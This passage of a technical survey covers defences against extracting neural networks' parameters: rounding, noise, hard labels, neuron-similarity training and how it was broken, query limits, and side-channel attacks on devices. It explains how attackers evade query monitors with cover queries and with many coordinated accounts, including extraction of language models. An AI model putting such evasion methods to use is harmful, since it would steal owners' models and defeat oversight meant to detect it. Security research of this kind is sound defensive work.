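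The report gives 18 bits as the safe limit in its abstract and 16 in its text. Its own results don't fully support either number, since five of six attacks succeeded at 18 bits and one of six at 16. In a single trial on a network with two hidden layers, the copy's error was only about 11% even at 8 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changes the outputs by about 0.1% on average, which many users would accept, but these tests don't establish that it is safe. All the networks were also tiny, with at most about 3,300 parameters.

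### Low-precision arithmetic

Noman and colleagues' server calculated with 64 bits and rounded only the final answer. A network that computes in 16 bits rounds at every step, which is harder to work around. Abad and colleagues found that attempts to cross a single neuron's boundary gave usable data at least 97% of the time with 64- and 32-bit arithmetic, but only 1–2% of the time with 16-bit arithmetic. At 32 bits, about half of the wider steps that passed the attacker's check had in fact crossed a boundary.

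But some low-precision arithmetic creates a new weakness. Services that compute on encrypted or secret-shared data often use whole numbers that wrap around, so with four bits, 15 + 1 gives 0. A tiny change in the input can then make the output jump. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used these jumps to recover all the parameters of networks with smooth activation functions, at much lower precision than earlier attacks needed.

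### Adding noise

If the server adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each output, a slope estimated from two points 0.001 apart has a typical error of 14. The attacker can repeat each query and average the answers, but the error falls only with the square root of the number of repetitions. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 20,000 answers per point. With points 0.8 apart, the error is about 0.02 without repetition.

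Noman and colleagues did not test noise, but they expect it to raise the number of queries instead of making extraction impossible. Random rounding could even help the attacker. Ordinary rounding to two decimals always turns 1.497 into 1.50. If the server instead rounds it up to 1.50 in 70% of cases and down to 1.49 in the rest, the average of repeated answers approaches 1.497.

The server could prevent averaging over repeated queries by always using the same noise for the same input. The attacker would then have to average over slightly different inputs. But an honest user whose input got a wrong answer would get the same wrong answer every time.

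### Withholding the scores

Some services return probabilities instead of logits, which hides very little. If p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities of two classes and z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> are their logits, then

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}=z_1-z_2$$

An attacker who sees only probabilities can still use them to calculate the differences between logits, and the slopes of these differences change at the same critical points. Rounding makes the probabilities less useful when the network is confident. If two logits are 10 apart, the less likely class has a probability of about 0.00005, which becomes zero when the server rounds to three decimals.

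Returning only the winning class removes the slopes, so the attacker has to follow the decision boundary instead. With two classes, each answer carries at most one bit of information, so locating one boundary point to 15 decimal places takes about 50 queries. This slows the attack but doesn't stop it. Li and colleagues copied small convolutional networks from labels alone and concluded that hiding the logits doesn't protect such networks once the attacker knows the architecture. Keeping the architecture secret doesn't protect networks around the size of LeNet-5 either, because Liu and colleagues can recover it from labels too.

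Hard labels are still a serious obstacle for attacks on larger networks. In 2025 Ito and colleagues considered it an open problem whether hard-label attacks could cope with the numerical errors that build up in deep layers, and the networks they extracted a year later had only 16 neurons per layer. But hard labels also keep honest users from seeing how confident the network is. A hospital that wants a doctor to check all uncertain cases, for example, needs confidence scores.

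An owner who can't prevent copying may still be able to prove that it happened. Li and colleagues found that their copies kept the originals' watermarks, which are unusual responses that an owner trains into a network as evidence of ownership.

### Training neurons to be alike

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, left the answers alone and changed the training. They wanted neurons in the same layer to switch at the same inputs, so that the attacker would measure several neurons at once. They added a penalty for differences between the neurons' weights:

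$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2$$

Here 𝓛<sub>task</sub> is the usual training error, w<sub>i</sub> and w<sub>j</sub> are the weights of two neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Neurons A and B in the small network have weights (2, −1) and (1, 1), so the penalty is 1 + 4 = 5 before multiplying by λ. If training changed B's weights to (2.1, −0.9), the penalty would fall to 0.02.

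If A and this new B switched together, the change in slope would be 3 × (2, −1) − (2.1, −0.9) = (3.9, −2.1). The attacker would calculate the signature (1, −0.54), which belongs to neither neuron.

Kurian and Aysu tested the defence on fully connected networks with 784 inputs and two to eight hidden layers. The attack extracted the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours but had not extracted the protected ones after 48 hours. Accuracy on handwritten digits changed by less than one percentage point, sometimes improving, and the protected networks ran just as fast. Protecting the first layer was enough, because the attack can't reach the other layers without it.

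They acknowledged that the defence doesn't improve security in theory. They also calculated the probability that a random input puts the two least similar neurons in different states. By their calculation, the defence reduced this probability from 0.74 to 0.0017 in one network, but their formula leaves out the biases. In the example, A switches at (0, 1), where the new B, with its old bias of −2, has a sum of −2.9. A step of 0.001 changes that sum by at most about 0.002, so B stays inactive and the attacker measures A alone.

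### Why the defence failed

*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with steps of up to about 0.00003, none of nearly 1.6 million measurements in the protected networks switched two first-layer neurons at once. The attacker therefore got clean signatures, and the attack failed only at the stage of sorting them by neuron.

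The original program assigns two signatures to the same neuron if enough of their entries agree, and with 784 inputs, ten matching entries are enough. Training the neurons to be similar produces many accidental matches, and a single wrong match can merge two groups. In the protected networks that Wu and colleagues examined, the program put all the neurons in the layer into one group.

Their replacement, SimBreak, compares all the entries that both signatures contain. For signatures u and v, it finds the factor that makes v fit u best and calculates the remaining difference:

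$$c=\frac{u\cdot v}{v\cdot v},\qquad D=\frac{\lVert u-c\,v\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, −4) agree in three of four entries, so a rule that requires three matches would merge them. SimBreak gives D = 0.998, close to the maximum of 1, and keeps them separate. It also checks whether the biases agree after multiplication by the same factor, which separates neurons with parallel critical lines.

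With this change, Wu and colleagues recovered every first-layer signature in six protected networks, where the original program had recovered none. The largest relative error was about 0.0000002. They did not extract the complete networks, but the defence had relied on making the first layer unrecoverable. Making the neurons identical, including their biases, wouldn't restore the defence, because a copy can replace them with a single neuron.

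### How low would a query limit have to be?

Extraction takes many queries, so an owner could limit how many each customer may send. The table shows how long some published attacks would take with one account and an illustrative limit of 10,000 queries a day. The query count for the first network comes from Coqueret and colleagues.

| Attack | Network | Queries | Time with one account |
|---|---|---|---|
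| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Three hidden layers, 1,110 parameters | 228,000 | 23 days |
| Liu and colleagues | Small convolutional network, architecture unknown | 1.5 million | 5 months |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | One hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | 3 million | 10 months |
| Noman and colleagues | About 3,300 parameters, outputs rounded to 20 bits | 9 million | 2.5 years |
| *Navigating the Deep* | Eight hidden layers, 25,178 parameters | 900 million | 246 years |

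The limit is more effective for larger networks. In Kurian and Aysu's tests, recovering unprotected networks with two hidden layers took about 100 queries per parameter. At that rate, recovering the 132 million weights of VGG-11 would take 13 billion queries, or about 3,600 years with one account. Rounding the outputs makes the limit more effective still, because the attacker has to send more queries.

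But an attacker can open more accounts. Many of the searches for critical points don't depend on one another, so a hundred accounts could reduce ten months to about three days. The limit also affects honest customers. A security camera that sends one picture a second makes 86,400 queries a day, which is far above the limit in this example and would reach 3 million in five weeks.

### Spotting the attacker

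The search for a critical point produces unusual queries, because it keeps halving the gap between two inputs. A gap of 3 shrinks to about three millionths after 20 halvings. An honest customer is unlikely to send two pictures that differ so slightly.

Several monitoring systems look for abnormal queries. PRADA examines the distribution of consecutive queries, while SEAT uses a trained network to recognise suspiciously similar ones. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, such methods work well against large numbers of structured queries but may fail if the attacker imitates normal use. As *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) points out, these systems examine only the queries, so they can't check whether the customer is building a copy.

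An attacker can hide the search among harmless cover queries. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) tested this on decision trees, a simpler kind of model, with up to 40 cover queries for each real one. At that ratio, an extraction that needs 3 million queries would take 123 million in total. Even an imperfect monitor therefore makes a query limit more effective, because hiding from it takes extra queries.

Spreading the attack over many accounts makes each one look less suspicious. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies populations of customers in which as few as 0.5% work together. It draws on the square-root law of covert communication, which implies that hiding twice as much takes about four times the traffic. However, this research mainly concerns attackers who train a copy of a language model on the model's answers. Their queries can look like ordinary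 questions, so they are probably harder to detect than a search for critical points.

### An attacker who also holds the device

Rounding the output has no effect on the signal from a neuron's ReLU. If a device rounds the small network's output to whole numbers, it returns 0 at both y = 0.9 and y = 1.1. But an attacker who measures the device's emission can still see that neuron A is active at the first point and inactive at the second. Coqueret and colleagues used the network's outputs only for the copy's last layer, so adding noise to them would interfere with that step but not with the recovery of the hidden layers.

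Output restrictions affect some attackers with access to the machine. The attack through Intel's power counters combines neuron states with slopes of the numerical outputs, so returning only hard labels would block it in its published form. An attacker who can read the states could switch to Coqueret and colleagues' method, which doesn't use slopes. Correlation power analysis needs only known inputs and traces, so rounding the final answer doesn't affect it. Low-precision arithmetic inside the chip makes correlation power analysis harder, because neighbouring weights then often give the same sum, as Qaiss and colleagues found.

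Similar neurons would not be an obstacle, because each ReLU's position in the trace shows which neuron it belongs to. Kurian and Aysu explicitly excluded side channels from their threat model. Server monitoring is also useless once the attacker has the device in a laboratory. The device could check its own inputs for the halving pattern, which Coqueret and colleagues' search also produces, but this would take memory and time.

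A cap on the number of runs could still help, because recovering weights from emissions usually takes many runs. If the device allowed only one run a second, collecting the 5.2 million traces needed for Coqueret and colleagues' small MobileNet would take 60 days, and collecting the 870 million for their fully connected network would take nearly 28 years. A cap wouldn't protect the architecture, which attackers can often read from a single trace, or stop Hermes, which copied weights from a recording of one classification.

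A camera that has to process ten pictures a second couldn't work under such a limit, and a lifetime cap of 5 million runs would disable it after six days. The device would also have to prevent its owner from resetting the limit. If every camera of the same model contains the same network, an attacker can buy several and recover different neurons from each.
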